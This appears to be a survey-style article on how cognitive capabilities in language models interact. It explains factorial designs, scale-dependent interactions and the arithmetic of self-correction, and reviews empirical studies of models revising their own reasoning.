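# Interaction effects among cognitive capabilities in AI systems

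## What it means for capabilities to interact

An interaction effect among cognitive capabilities is a gap between an AI system's performance on a task that requires several abilities at once and the performance expected from measuring those abilities separately. The subject comes up mostly with large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that now write code, work through proofs, search the web and comment on the quality of their own answers. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that developers mostly build and test such abilities one at a time, while many real tasks require several together. In one of the paper's examples, answering a question about the trend in Tokyo's rainfall requires a web search and then analysis of the results.

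Separate test scores are enough to predict how an AI system will perform only if its abilities simply add up. If the abilities help or hinder one another, a prediction based on those scores can be too high or too low, and a developer who relied on it might discover the error only after release.

### Capabilities, reasoning and metacognition

A capability is something a system can do under suitable conditions. This differs from what the system tends to do, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) calls its propensities. A model may be able to check its arithmetic but not do so unless prompted. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, may also make its behaviour in tests differ from its behaviour in use.

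Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw on psychology and neuroscience to divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites in which the basic faculties work together. Because the taxonomy describes what a system accomplishes without specifying how, it can be used for a neural network whose internals look nothing like a brain's.

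Burnell and colleagues include composite faculties because the basic faculties overlap and build on one another. But their proposed evaluation produces a profile of ten scores, each compared with the scores of a sample of human adults. A low score for problem solving could come from a weak faculty or from sound faculties that combine badly, and a developer cannot tell which from the profile alone.

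Reasoning, in this taxonomy, is drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences. It includes mathematics and deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, as well as less certain methods: generalising from cases, guessing at the best explanation and arguing from analogy. Automatic pattern matching typically does not count, though it is hard to rule out because most tests record only the answer. The term "reasoning model" refers more narrowly to a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. This training does not guarantee that the model can reason in the sense defined here.

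Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. Monitoring means judging how one's own work is going, and control means changing course because of that judgement. A student who senses that a proof has gone wrong is monitoring, and if she then switches to another approach, she is exercising control. Monitoring can work while control fails, as when she senses the problem but continues with the same approach.

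Calibration belongs to monitoring. A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Whether its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones is a different property, which has its own measures. Abstention means declining to answer when a question has no answer or the system does not know it. It counts as control, at least when the system abstains because it judges that it does not know.

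Self-correction means finding and repairing an error in one's own output, with or without outside feedback. Burnell and colleagues classify noticing errors as monitoring and fixing them as control, so self-correction involves both. Repairing a faulty deduction also takes deduction. Reasoning and self-correction therefore can't be cleanly separated, which is part of why it is hard to measure how they combine.

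Researchers who study language models do not agree on what metacognition is. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Yale and the University of California, Irvine, found no clear definition in the literature. Many papers use the word for simply reflecting on and revising an answer, which matches the psychological concept only loosely. Among the narrower definitions in the survey, one group uses it for the ability to judge competence from internal representations, and another for a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A stricter definition requires observable signs that a model maintained its performance by changing strategy when the constraints of the task changed. Although Liu and colleagues take a broad view of metacognition, they conclude that current models are not capable of a robust form of it. They do list studies that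 find partial versions.

Researchers who report how "metacognition" combines with reasoning may have tested either an instruction to check the work or the model's stated confidence. Their results may not be comparable, because a finding about one need not hold for the other.

### Measuring neither, one and both

The basic test comes from factorial experiments, which try every combination of the factors under study. Two factors give four conditions: neither A nor B, A alone, B alone, and both. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which deals with pairs of medical treatments, defines the interaction in terms of the response rates in those four conditions:

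both − A alone − B alone + neither

Suppose an AI system succeeds on 20% of tasks with neither ability A nor B, 40% with only A, 30% with only B, and 60% with both. A alone adds 20 points and B alone adds 10. If each added the same amount whether or not the other was present, the system would reach 20 + 20 + 10 = 50% with both, which is the additive baseline. The observed 60% is 10 points above that baseline, matching the formula's result of 60 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 10. Equivalently, A adds 20 points without B and 30 with it.

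All four conditions are necessary. A common shortcut is ablation, which starts from the full system and removes one part at a time. In the example, removing A lowers success by 30 points and removing B lowers it by 20, for a total of 50, but the two together raised success by only 40. The extra 10 points appear because each removal also eliminates the interaction, so the total counts it twice. Without the "neither" condition, this double counting can't be detected. Liu (2026), a data scientist at Amazon, makes this criticism in the factorial study *More Is Not Always Better*, noting that earlier work on language-model agents used one-at-a-time ablation at best.

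The contrast is also noisy because it combines the sampling error of four measurements. With 100 separate questions in each condition, the standard error of that 10-point interaction is about 9 points, so the example would be weak evidence of an interaction. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes roughly 340 questions per condition. Using the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces the error, because a question that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the others.

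Conventions differ between fields and papers. *PRISM* (2026), which studies language models used to judge answers, divides the same contrast by four, so 10 points would appear as 2.5.

Interactions are also easy to misidentify in designs with more than two factors. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) varied three features of a coding request at three levels each: the output format, the persona assigned to the model, and the urgency of the wording. They tested all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the sum of the features' separate effects. The largest shortfall came from GPT-4o-mini when the prompt combined a request for JSON (a structured data format), an expert persona and a moderately urgent tone. It scored 12.2 percentage points below the additive prediction, or 20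 of the 164 problems. Jadhav and colleagues call this shortfall a three-way interaction, but it also includes any interactions between pairs of features, so it cannot show that all three features were needed to cause it.

### What the combined result can look like

The additive baseline is a poor expectation for tasks in which every component has to succeed. Suppose a model reads charts correctly 90% of the time and does the calculation that follows correctly 80% of the time. If the two kinds of failure are independent, it should get 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of chart problems right, which is the product baseline.

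The 72% is lower than the success rate for either ability alone, even though neither has interfered with the other. The actual rate can differ from 72% without any interference, depending on how much the failures overlap. If the model would also get the sum wrong on every chart it misreads, the joint rate rises to 80%. If the failures never coincide, the rate falls to 100 − 10 − 20 = 70%. The result implies that combining the abilities has made at least one of them worse only if the rate is below 70%. If it is above 80%, either the task did not require both abilities or one of them improved the other.

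Zhong and colleagues report a weakest-link pattern in released models, in which joint performance stays close to, or below, the weaker of two abilities. By the arithmetic above, components that do not affect each other at all can produce this pattern.

Synergy is a joint result above the experimenter's chosen baseline. Zhong and colleagues also mention compensation, where a strong ability makes up for a weak one. Interference is a loss of performance when another capability or component is added. Liu uses this operational definition, which does not commit to a cause. Interference is easy to confuse with negative interaction, but a component that lowers scores by five percentage points wherever it is added causes interference without interacting with any other component on the percentage scale.

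*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) gives an example of interference in a database agent. The agent had two kinds of memory from earlier attempts: facts about the database, and reflections that laid out a plan. It solved 58.8% of tasks within five tries with reflections alone, but only 52.9% when it also had the facts. In one traced case, the plan began with listing the tables, and the agent did so in four of five attempts even though the stored facts already named the table it needed. This plausibly explains the drop, which is interference by Liu's definition. Calculating an interaction would also require the success rates with facts alone and with no memory.

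### The answer depends on the scale

In the example with success rates of 20%, 40%, 30% and 60%, the interaction was +10 percentage points. But A alone doubles the success rate and B alone multiplies it by 1.5, and 0.2 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.6, which is the observed rate with both. The interaction is therefore zero on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. Using odds (successes divided by failures) or ratios of failure rates also changes the result.

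| Scale | Success predicted for both | Success observed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 60% | 60% | none |
| Odds ratio | 53.3% | 60% | odds 1.31 times the prediction |
| Ratio of failure rates | 47.5% | 60% | failures 0.76 times the prediction |

The last row is perhaps the most unsettling, because a failure rate is only 100% minus the success rate, yet switching from one to the other produces a sizeable interaction where there was none.

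*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of the two usual scales, additive or multiplicative. Let A, B, both and neither stand for the outcome with only the first factor, only the second, both, or neither. No interaction on the additive scale means that both = A + B − neither, and no interaction on the multiplicative scale means that both × neither = A × B. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (A − neither) × (B − neither) = 0, which holds only if one of the factors does nothing. So wherever two abilities both matter, someone can find an interaction by picking the scale, and a claim that they interact is incomplete without the scale.

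Curvature usually causes this. *Discourse on measurement* gives the example of memory experiments, where two manipulations can have additive effects on the strength of a memory and still appear to interact in the rate of recall, because recall need not rise linearly with strength. Benchmark scores also have a ceiling. If A and B each lift a model from 50% to 85% on their own, the pair cannot reach 120%, so a negative interaction in percentage points is certain. *PRISM* runs into the same ambiguity with model judges. When prompts asked the judges to change the weights they gave to two properties of an answer at once, the interactions were about a third the size of the main effects. The paper notes that these measurements cannot distinguish between instructions that altered one another's effect on the weights and a score that is a curved function of those weights.

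Some interactions survive any change of scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states that an order-preserving transformation can remove an interaction if and only if the lines for the two conditions do not cross on a graph. A factor that helps in one setting and hurts in another is therefore much better evidence of an interaction than a factor that merely helps more in one than in the other. The coding study offers a possible example, in which combinations that included JSON hurt the GPT-4o models, while structured formats improved the results of o3-mini, a reasoning model. However, o3-mini also ran at a different sampling temperature and with eight times the output allowance, which may partly explain the reversal.

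The choice of scale depends on the question. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends absolute differences for public health, where the concern is how many people fall ill, and a multiplicative model when the theory is that causes act in successive stages. The same division seems sensible for AI. A developer who wants to know how many more customer requests will fail should use differences in percentage points. Somebody studying a task in which one step feeds the next has reason to start with a multiplicative model.

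### Two meanings of "emergent"

Language model researchers often call an ability emergent when small models lack it and it appears, sometimes abruptly, as developers scale the models up. In an older usage, which Zhong and colleagues trace to Philip Anderson's 1972 work, emergent behaviour arises when components interact and is not predictable from the components alone.

A sudden rise with scale does not require any interaction. If a ten-step task needs every step to be right, raising success per step from 80% to 90% to 99% raises success on the whole task from 11% to 35% to 90%. On a chart this looks like a new ability appearing, but the product baseline predicts all of it. Two abilities may also interact strongly in a single model, without any comparison across scales. Below, "emergent" has the joint-property sense, since only that sense concerns interaction effects. That sense also needs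 a baseline, because "the parts do not predict it" is vague until someone specifies the prediction.

### Why studies rely on substitutes

The two-by-two test assumes that an experimenter can switch A and B on and off, as drug trials do with a treatment and a control. Researchers have no dependable way to remove one capability from a trained language model and leave the rest intact, because the same numerical weights contribute to its deductions, its statements of confidence and its repairs. Burnell and colleagues describe a related difficulty with systems that combine a model with tools and instructions. Companies often do not disclose how these systems work inside, and the components may be hard to separate. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the system as a whole, which is reasonable for judging a product but provides no results for the "A alone" and "B alone" conditions.

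Most studies switch something other than the capability itself, very often a prompt. Liu's experiment concerns agent scaffolds, the prompts, tools and memory that engineers build around a model so that it can act over several steps. In it, "planning" is an instruction to break the task into sub-goals, and "reflection" is a request for self-evaluation after each step. A model that plans unprompted will still plan in the "off" condition, so the experiment measures the effect of the instruction, not of the ability to plan.

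A prompt meant to improve one ability can also change another. When Zhong and colleagues gave the model Gemini 1.5 Flash a system prompt designed to improve its image recognition, its image recognition score rose by 6.2 points on their scale, but its reasoning score fell by 3.3. An experimenter who assumed that only one ability had changed would have misread any change in the combined score.

Tools can be switched off more cleanly, since a model cannot use a compiler it has no access to. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tests all eight combinations of a translation model, compiler feedback and search on writing mathematics in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. However, the condition with no tools is a one-shot answer, while the other seven let the agent work in a loop. If the loop improves results by itself, its benefit is subtracted when calculating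 the interaction between any two tools, and will look like a negative interaction between them.

Other researchers compare a model before and after a stage of training. Unlike prompting, training has the advantage of changing the abilities themselves, but it seldom changes only one thing. For example, Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback can systematically alter a model's internal uncertainty, so a stage meant to make answers more helpful may also change metacognition.

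Comparing different models is the easiest substitute, but also the weakest. If models that reason well also catch more of their own errors, the two abilities are correlated, but model size alone could explain that. Liu and colleagues report, from a limited set of data points, that larger models generally do better on metacognitive measures. Finding an interaction would require comparing how much error-catching helps a model that reasons badly with how much it helps one that reasons well, with size, training data and everything else held equal. Companies seldom release models matched in this way.

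## Logical inference combined with self-correction

A model that revises its answers can change its score only by correcting wrong answers or by replacing right answers with wrong ones. Simple algebra on these two effects does much to settle whether catching errors helps a good reasoner as much as a bad one. It also helps in interpreting the experiments, several of which measure the corrections but not the new errors.

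### The steps of a correction

Suppose a model solving a word problem writes that a 20% discount on a $50 coat leaves $30 to pay. To reach the right answer, it has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. Self-correction also includes leaving correct steps alone, as the model would need to do if it had written $40.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. If each step depends on the one before, the chance of repairing a wrong answer is the product of the success rates at each step. A model that detects 75% of its errors, locates half of those it detects and fixes 80% of those it locates will repair 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 30% of its wrong answers. Self-correction can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If the model raises a false alarm on 10% of its right answers, and half of those revisions end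 in a wrong answer, it spoils 5% of its right answers. The repair calculation is only approximate, since a model can also solve the problem again and get it right without finding the mistake.

### Accuracy after revision

Let a be first-pass accuracy, b the chance that revision spoils a right answer, and c the chance that it repairs a wrong one. The right answers after revision are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the model repaired:

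accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Self-correction can help one model and hurt another even when their checking skill is identical. With b = 0.05 and c = 0.30, as in the example above, a model that starts at 60% accuracy keeps 57 points and gains 12, so it rises to 69%. A model that starts at 90% keeps 85.5 points and gains only 3, so it falls to 88.5%.

Revision raises accuracy when repairs outnumber losses, or (1 − a)c > ab. The break-even condition is therefore c/b = a/(1 − a). In the example, c/b is 6, so revision helps below a first-pass accuracy of 85.7% and hurts above it. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and notes that the required ratio rises steeply, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. A model at 95% that changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones will lose accuracy even if it repairs every wrong answer. *Confidence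 v.s. Critique* (2024) presents an earlier version of the decomposition, in which "confidence" is 1 − b and "critique" is c.

The four scores in the example can be used in the factorial test. The score is 60% with neither better reasoning nor revision, 90% with better reasoning alone, 69% with revision alone, and 88.5% with both, so the interaction is 88.5 − 90 − 69 + 60 = −10.5 points. Revision raises the weaker reasoner's score and lowers the better reasoner's, so no change of scale can remove the interaction. Neither ability interfered with the other, since b and c were the same throughout. The interaction arises because the better reasoner has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil.

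Skill at repairing errors partly substitutes for good first-pass reasoning, while leaving correct work alone becomes more valuable as reasoning improves. Raising *c* by one point adds 1 − *a* points to the final score, which is 0.4 points for the weaker model here and 0.1 for the stronger. Lowering *b* by one point adds *a* points, which is 0.6 for the weaker model and 0.9 for the stronger.

The formula also extends to several rounds of revision. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats b and c as constant from round to round, so accuracy moves towards c/(b + c), the same 85.7% as the break-even point. The model that started at 60% reaches about 79% after three rounds and never passes 85.7%, while the model that started at 90% falls towards it.

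Constant rates are a strong assumption, because a model is likely to fix its easiest errors first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through a third round, to 68% and 61%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, and a model can often fix a slip by checking its work again, whereas a wrongly set-up problem has to be reworked. If this explanation is right, c falls as a rises, and strong reasoners gain even less from revision than the fixed-rate formula implies. It remains a hypothesis because the experiments covered only three models.

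### Early failures without feedback

Interest in self-correction cooled after *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. In one test, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 problems correctly at first and 183 after a round of revision. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that most of the studies below also use.

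Reitich reanalysed those totals. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 corrected between zero and nine of them and changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones. The published figures are therefore consistent with GPT-4 correcting every error and still scoring lower. At 95.5% initial accuracy, the rate of correcting wrong answers has to be 21 times the rate of spoiling right ones to keep the score level, so a lower score is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could correct its reasoning.

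Huang and colleagues also ran a version that used the correct answers to request revisions only where GPT-4 had been wrong. The score rose to 195. Because correct answers were left unrevised, GPT-4 must have fixed exactly four of its nine errors. This method is impractical when the answers aren't already known, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on knowing when to revise.

Tyen and colleagues (2023) attributed the difficulty to locating errors, because the models they tested could not reliably find the mistaken step in a chain of reasoning but could repair it once shown where it was. By contrast, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that self-correction works without feedback if the prompt does not hint at whether the answer is right or wrong and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is zero. Its evidence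 comes from four models and six datasets, without error bars. The argument about prompts fits the formula reasonably well, because a prompt that implies a mistake would probably raise b.

### Errors that models miss in their own text

A model that fails to correct an error may be unable to repair it or may not try. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. One model explained that the answer was 2 when the user said that 1 + 1 is 3, but stopped without correcting the same statement when it was inserted into the model's reply.

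The test covers three kinds of error: trivial wrong answers, mistakes inserted into GSM8K solutions, and real mistakes from solutions that language models had written. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate when the error is in its own reply to its success rate when the user made the error. A model that reaches the right answer on 28% of problems in the first case and 80% in the second has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained as reasoning models, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

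These models had the capability to repair the errors but mostly lacked the propensity to do so, and two further experiments support that reading. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised the share of problems DeepSeek-V3 solved from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% solved by R1, the reasoning model built from V3. Tsui also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections, which cut the blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of those examples were not mathematical, while two of the three test sets consisted of mathematical reasoning, so the training seems to have taught the model to recheck its work more than it taught mathematics.

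When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share of these errors the models could have caught in their own work, because a model that misses an error both in its own output and in a user's message may lack the knowledge to catch it or may still not have tried. Planted errors seem to be much easier to catch, so the 64.5% should not be read as the share of their own errors that models could fix in ordinary use.

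A second limit, more important for the combination with reasoning, is that every item in the benchmark begins with an error. The experiment therefore measures c but not b, and a word that makes a model reconsider everything would score very well.

### Recovery from planted errors

A model's first-pass accuracy is a poor guide to how well it recovers from errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the opening of a solution, roughly the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Another model then altered the opening, for instance by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and the original model finished the solution with no hint of the change. In a second version, all seven models continued altered openings written by one other model.

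| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | Error in the model's own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

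Llama 3.3 and R1 have the same score on untouched problems, but R1 recovers from a planted error about twice as often. A developer could not have predicted this from the scores on untouched problems alone. Reasoning training may explain the difference, but R1 is also nine to ten times larger, and the two models differ in many other ways. QwQ is better evidence for the training's effect, since it outperforms two models more than twice its size. However, its advantage disappears when the opening is in another model's style. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's training may have made the skill depend on a familiar writing style.

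Recovery here means reaching a correct final answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which plants errors in a similar way, distinguishes three outcomes: the error carries through to a wrong answer, the model corrects it, or the model silently bypasses it by writing a right answer that did not depend on the faulty text. In a bypass, the model infers correctly without checking its work. Silver and colleagues saw both explicit corrections, such as a remark that the problem states a different discount, and implicit ones, in which the solution becomes correct again without comment. Some of the implicit cases could be bypasses, in which case the table overstates how well the models check their work.

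### Spontaneous and forced second thoughts

Tests with planted errors don't show how often models reconsider on their own, or whether doing so helps. DeepSeek's report on R1 had drawn attention to what became known as "aha moments", passages where a model interrupts itself with something like "Wait" and changes approach. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such changes in over a million reasoning traces. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and saved them at intervals, then used GPT-4o to flag traces in which the strategy changed midway. The tasks were competition mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid.

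d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found changes of strategy in 6.3% of traces. In the smallest model, traces with a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for traces without one. This comparison overstates the difference, because over four fifths of the changes occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. Within mathematics the gap was still large, at 14.4% against 32.7%, and when they compared traces on the same problem, a change of strategy was associated with a drop of about 8 points. On crosswords they found no reliable difference.

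Even comparing attempts at the same problem can't establish that reconsidering caused the harm, because a model is more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly.

In the paper's other experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro intervened by running the model again after its first attempt, with an added instruction to reconsider, and compared the two results. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, which gives b = 22.8% and c = 23.3%. If the second pass had been just another random attempt, corrections and losses should have been about equal, so the instruction had some effect. It is unclear whether it helped more than using the same amount of extra computation in another way, a comparison Huang and colleagues had urged researchers to make.

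With rates like these, the break-even starting accuracy is about 51%. A model that started at 60% with the same b and c would drop to 55.6%. The danger is clearer on crosswords, where the second pass spoiled 62% of the right answers and repaired only 7% of the wrong ones. The score still rose from 9.7% to 10.2%, but only because there were so few right answers to lose, so the net change alone is misleading.

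The gains were larger where the model's first attempt had shown high uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spread probability over possible next words. That makes sense because uncertain answers are more often wrong, so revising only those selects a group with a low a. How well this filter works depends on the model's calibration, or how closely its uncertainty tracks its errors.

### A prompt that organises the checking

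A general instruction to reconsider an answer doesn't tell the model how to find the error. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) instead uses a prompt that has the model plan the solution, monitor each step, and evaluate the result. These three phases come from the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. The paper tests the prompt on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary instruction-following model, and Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and reports a threefold increase in successful self-correction.

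The figure comes from volunteers who rated 580 pairs of answers, all by Qwen3-8B, without knowing which prompt had produced which.

| Of the answers with an initial error | Structured prompt | Other prompts combined |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 24 | 43 |
| Model acknowledged a possible error | 15 | 22 |
| Model identified the actual flaw | 14 | 12 |
| Model attempted a fix | 13 | 20 |
| Fix improved the answer | 12 | 7 |

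The share of errors repaired rose threefold, from 16% to 50%, while the number of repairs rose from seven to 12 in the same number of answers. Part of the difference comes from a plain prompt that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, under which the model repaired one of 20 errors. With step-by-step prompting it repaired three of 12, and the difference between that and 12 of 24 could easily be chance. The errors under each prompt also arose on different problems, so they may not have been equally hard to fix.

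With the structured prompt, the model diagnosed and then repaired nearly every error it acknowledged. With the other prompts, it acknowledged about half of its errors, identified the flaw in just over a quarter, and tried to fix more errors than it had diagnosed. This is consistent with Tyen and colleagues' conclusion that finding the faulty step is the bottleneck.

More repairs did not raise scores on word problems. With the structured prompt, Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score stayed at 91.7%, while Llama-3-8B's fell from 80.7% to 69.6%. Under the formula with fixed rates, the weaker reasoner should have gained more. But the formula assumes that adding a check doesn't change first-pass accuracy, and this prompt governs the reasoning from the first line. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the format's demands distracted Llama from the mathematics, which would mean that the prompt lowered a and that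 this is interference in the sense defined earlier.

The results were better when the task was to find and correct faults. On CorrectBench, a test of that kind, the prompt raised Llama's score from 52.9% to 68.1%. Ordinary step-by-step prompting raised it to 75.0%, so the improvement did not depend on the psychological structure. Elenjical and colleagues describe the structure as working in synergy with Qwen's trained reasoning, but on GSM8K it would be more accurate to say that the structure did little harm to Qwen's performance.

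### Checking behaviour in 15,282 traces

Reasoning models correct themselves more often in writing than ordinary models do. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model within the same families, using 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and six benchmarks, three of which include images. GPT-4o labelled each of the 15,282 traces for nine behaviours. Self-correction, meaning the revision of an earlier step or claim, occurred in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' traces and 3–15% of the ordinary models'. The reasoning models also considered alternative hypotheses and expressed uncertainty more often.

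The behaviours that increased were not those most closely associated with right answers. Nyandwi and colleagues define the "lift" of a behaviour as accuracy when it is present minus accuracy when it is absent:

| Behaviour | Lift, text tasks | Lift, image tasks | Much more common in reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 points | +72.2 points | no |
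| Self-correction | +12.4 points | +20.1 points | yes |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 points | +1.0 points | yes |
| Voicing uncertainty | −13.9 points | −16.1 points | yes |

The top row is somewhat suspect because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while judging whether the model's confidence suited its reasoning. On text tasks, 99.6% of the traces it approved were correct, so its approval probably depended partly on correctness. However, it seldom approved lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was poor.

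Lift also mixes the value of a behaviour with the circumstances that call for it. A trace that contains a correction usually contained an error first, so lift tends to compare attempts that had errors with attempts that didn't. Two further analyses reduce this problem. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces per question from one small model, Qwen3-4B, on 250 mathematics problems and compared traces on the same question. In the model's reasoning mode, traces with self-correction had a 27-point advantage, close to the 31 points for well-fitted confidence. Among traces with at least one detected flaw, those with self-correction were 39 points more accurate. The claim that training amplified the wrong behaviours is therefore less secure for self-correction than for voicing uncertainty, which made no difference when traces on the same question were compared.

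These results seem to conflict with d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's finding that second thoughts were associated with failure. However, Nyandwi and colleagues include the repair of a single step, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro count only cases where the model abandons its strategy. It seems plausible that small repairs usually help and that wholesale changes of approach are mostly a sign that the model is struggling, though neither study directly compares the two.

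Self-correction also helped larger models less. On a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, it raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter model by 30 points, but that of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family by only 5.9. The revision formula predicts a decline as *a* rises, although scores near the ceiling would also produce one.

The reasoning models did not do better on every task. On competition mathematics, they reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces with a detected flaw, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, which tests the ability to recognise the form of an argument, the ordinary models recovered more often (24.5% compared with 11.1%) and had the higher overall score. They also took more shortcuts there, and the shortcuts tended to work. This exception matters for logical inference because LogiQA2 was the study's only dedicated test of logical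 reasoning in text.

### How reinforcement learning rewards checking

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program compares each attempt's final answer with a known one or runs tests on it, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. An attempt in which the model makes a mistake, backtracks and reaches the correct answer receives the same reward as one without mistakes. Training therefore strengthens any inference and checking in the successful attempts, without anyone having to label the corrections.

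If checking within a trace works like revision, the average reward is the accuracy given by the formula. On problems where the model's first line of reasoning succeeds 20% of the time, a one-point rise in c adds 0.8 points of reward, while a one-point cut in b adds only 0.2. At a 90% success rate, the same changes add 0.1 and 0.9. Training on hard problems should therefore mainly teach a model to fix wrong reasoning, and training on easy ones should mainly teach it to leave correct reasoning alone. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a measured result.

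The reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied habits such as verification (checking intermediate results) and backtracking (abandoning a failing approach), and Nyandwi and colleagues credit them with identifying behaviours that predict how well a model will respond to reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 72B recovered from over 40% of planted errors, although neither was marketed as a reasoning model, which suggests that the later training amplifies an ability the models already had.

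Teaching correction by example has had mixed results, and the source of the errors may explain why. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The models hardly improved, even on simple tasks, and sometimes flagged their own errors and then repeated them. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between artificial errors and those a model makes itself, and argue that reinforcement learning works because the model trains on its own mistakes. Tsui's training on traces written by reasoning models succeeded, but the test used planted errors, so this result does not contradict the failure of Wu and colleagues' models to correct their own.

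A model may learn to correct itself without a final stage of reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3-7B from before that stage, when developers had trained them only to imitate example responses. The version trained on reasoning examples corrected itself in 34.5% of traces, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version. Tsui counted words like "Wait" and "However" in training examples and found that the median example contains none in several standard training sets but 170 in one collection written by reasoning models. Those models had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

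Such training does not always increase checking, either. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's runs, the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 31% to 35% over 950 steps, but it did not change strategy more often. These were short runs on small models. Even so, a better score after reinforcement learning may come from a higher a. Working out how much each factor contributed to the gain would require measuring a, b and c in the same model before and after training, which none of these studies did.

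### Correction with an outside signal

When a sound external signal, rather than the model, decides which answers need revision, it never rejects correct ones, so b falls to zero and revision can no longer lower accuracy. Accuracy after revision becomes a + (1 − a)c. With c = 0.30, the model at 60% rises to 72% and the one at 90% rises to 93%. The interaction is still −9 percentage points, but both models lose exactly 30% of their failures, so it is zero on the scale of failure ratios. The crossing interaction, which no change of scale could remove, disappears because it came from revisions that spoiled correct answers.

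A proof checker comes closest to giving a model a reliable signal of whether its reasoning is correct. A system like Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, and it never sends a correct proof back for repair. When it rejects a proof, it also reports where the error is, so the model doesn't have to detect and locate errors itself, which it does badly. However, the checker verifies only the proof of the formal statement, so it will accept a valid proof even if the model mistranslated the original problem.

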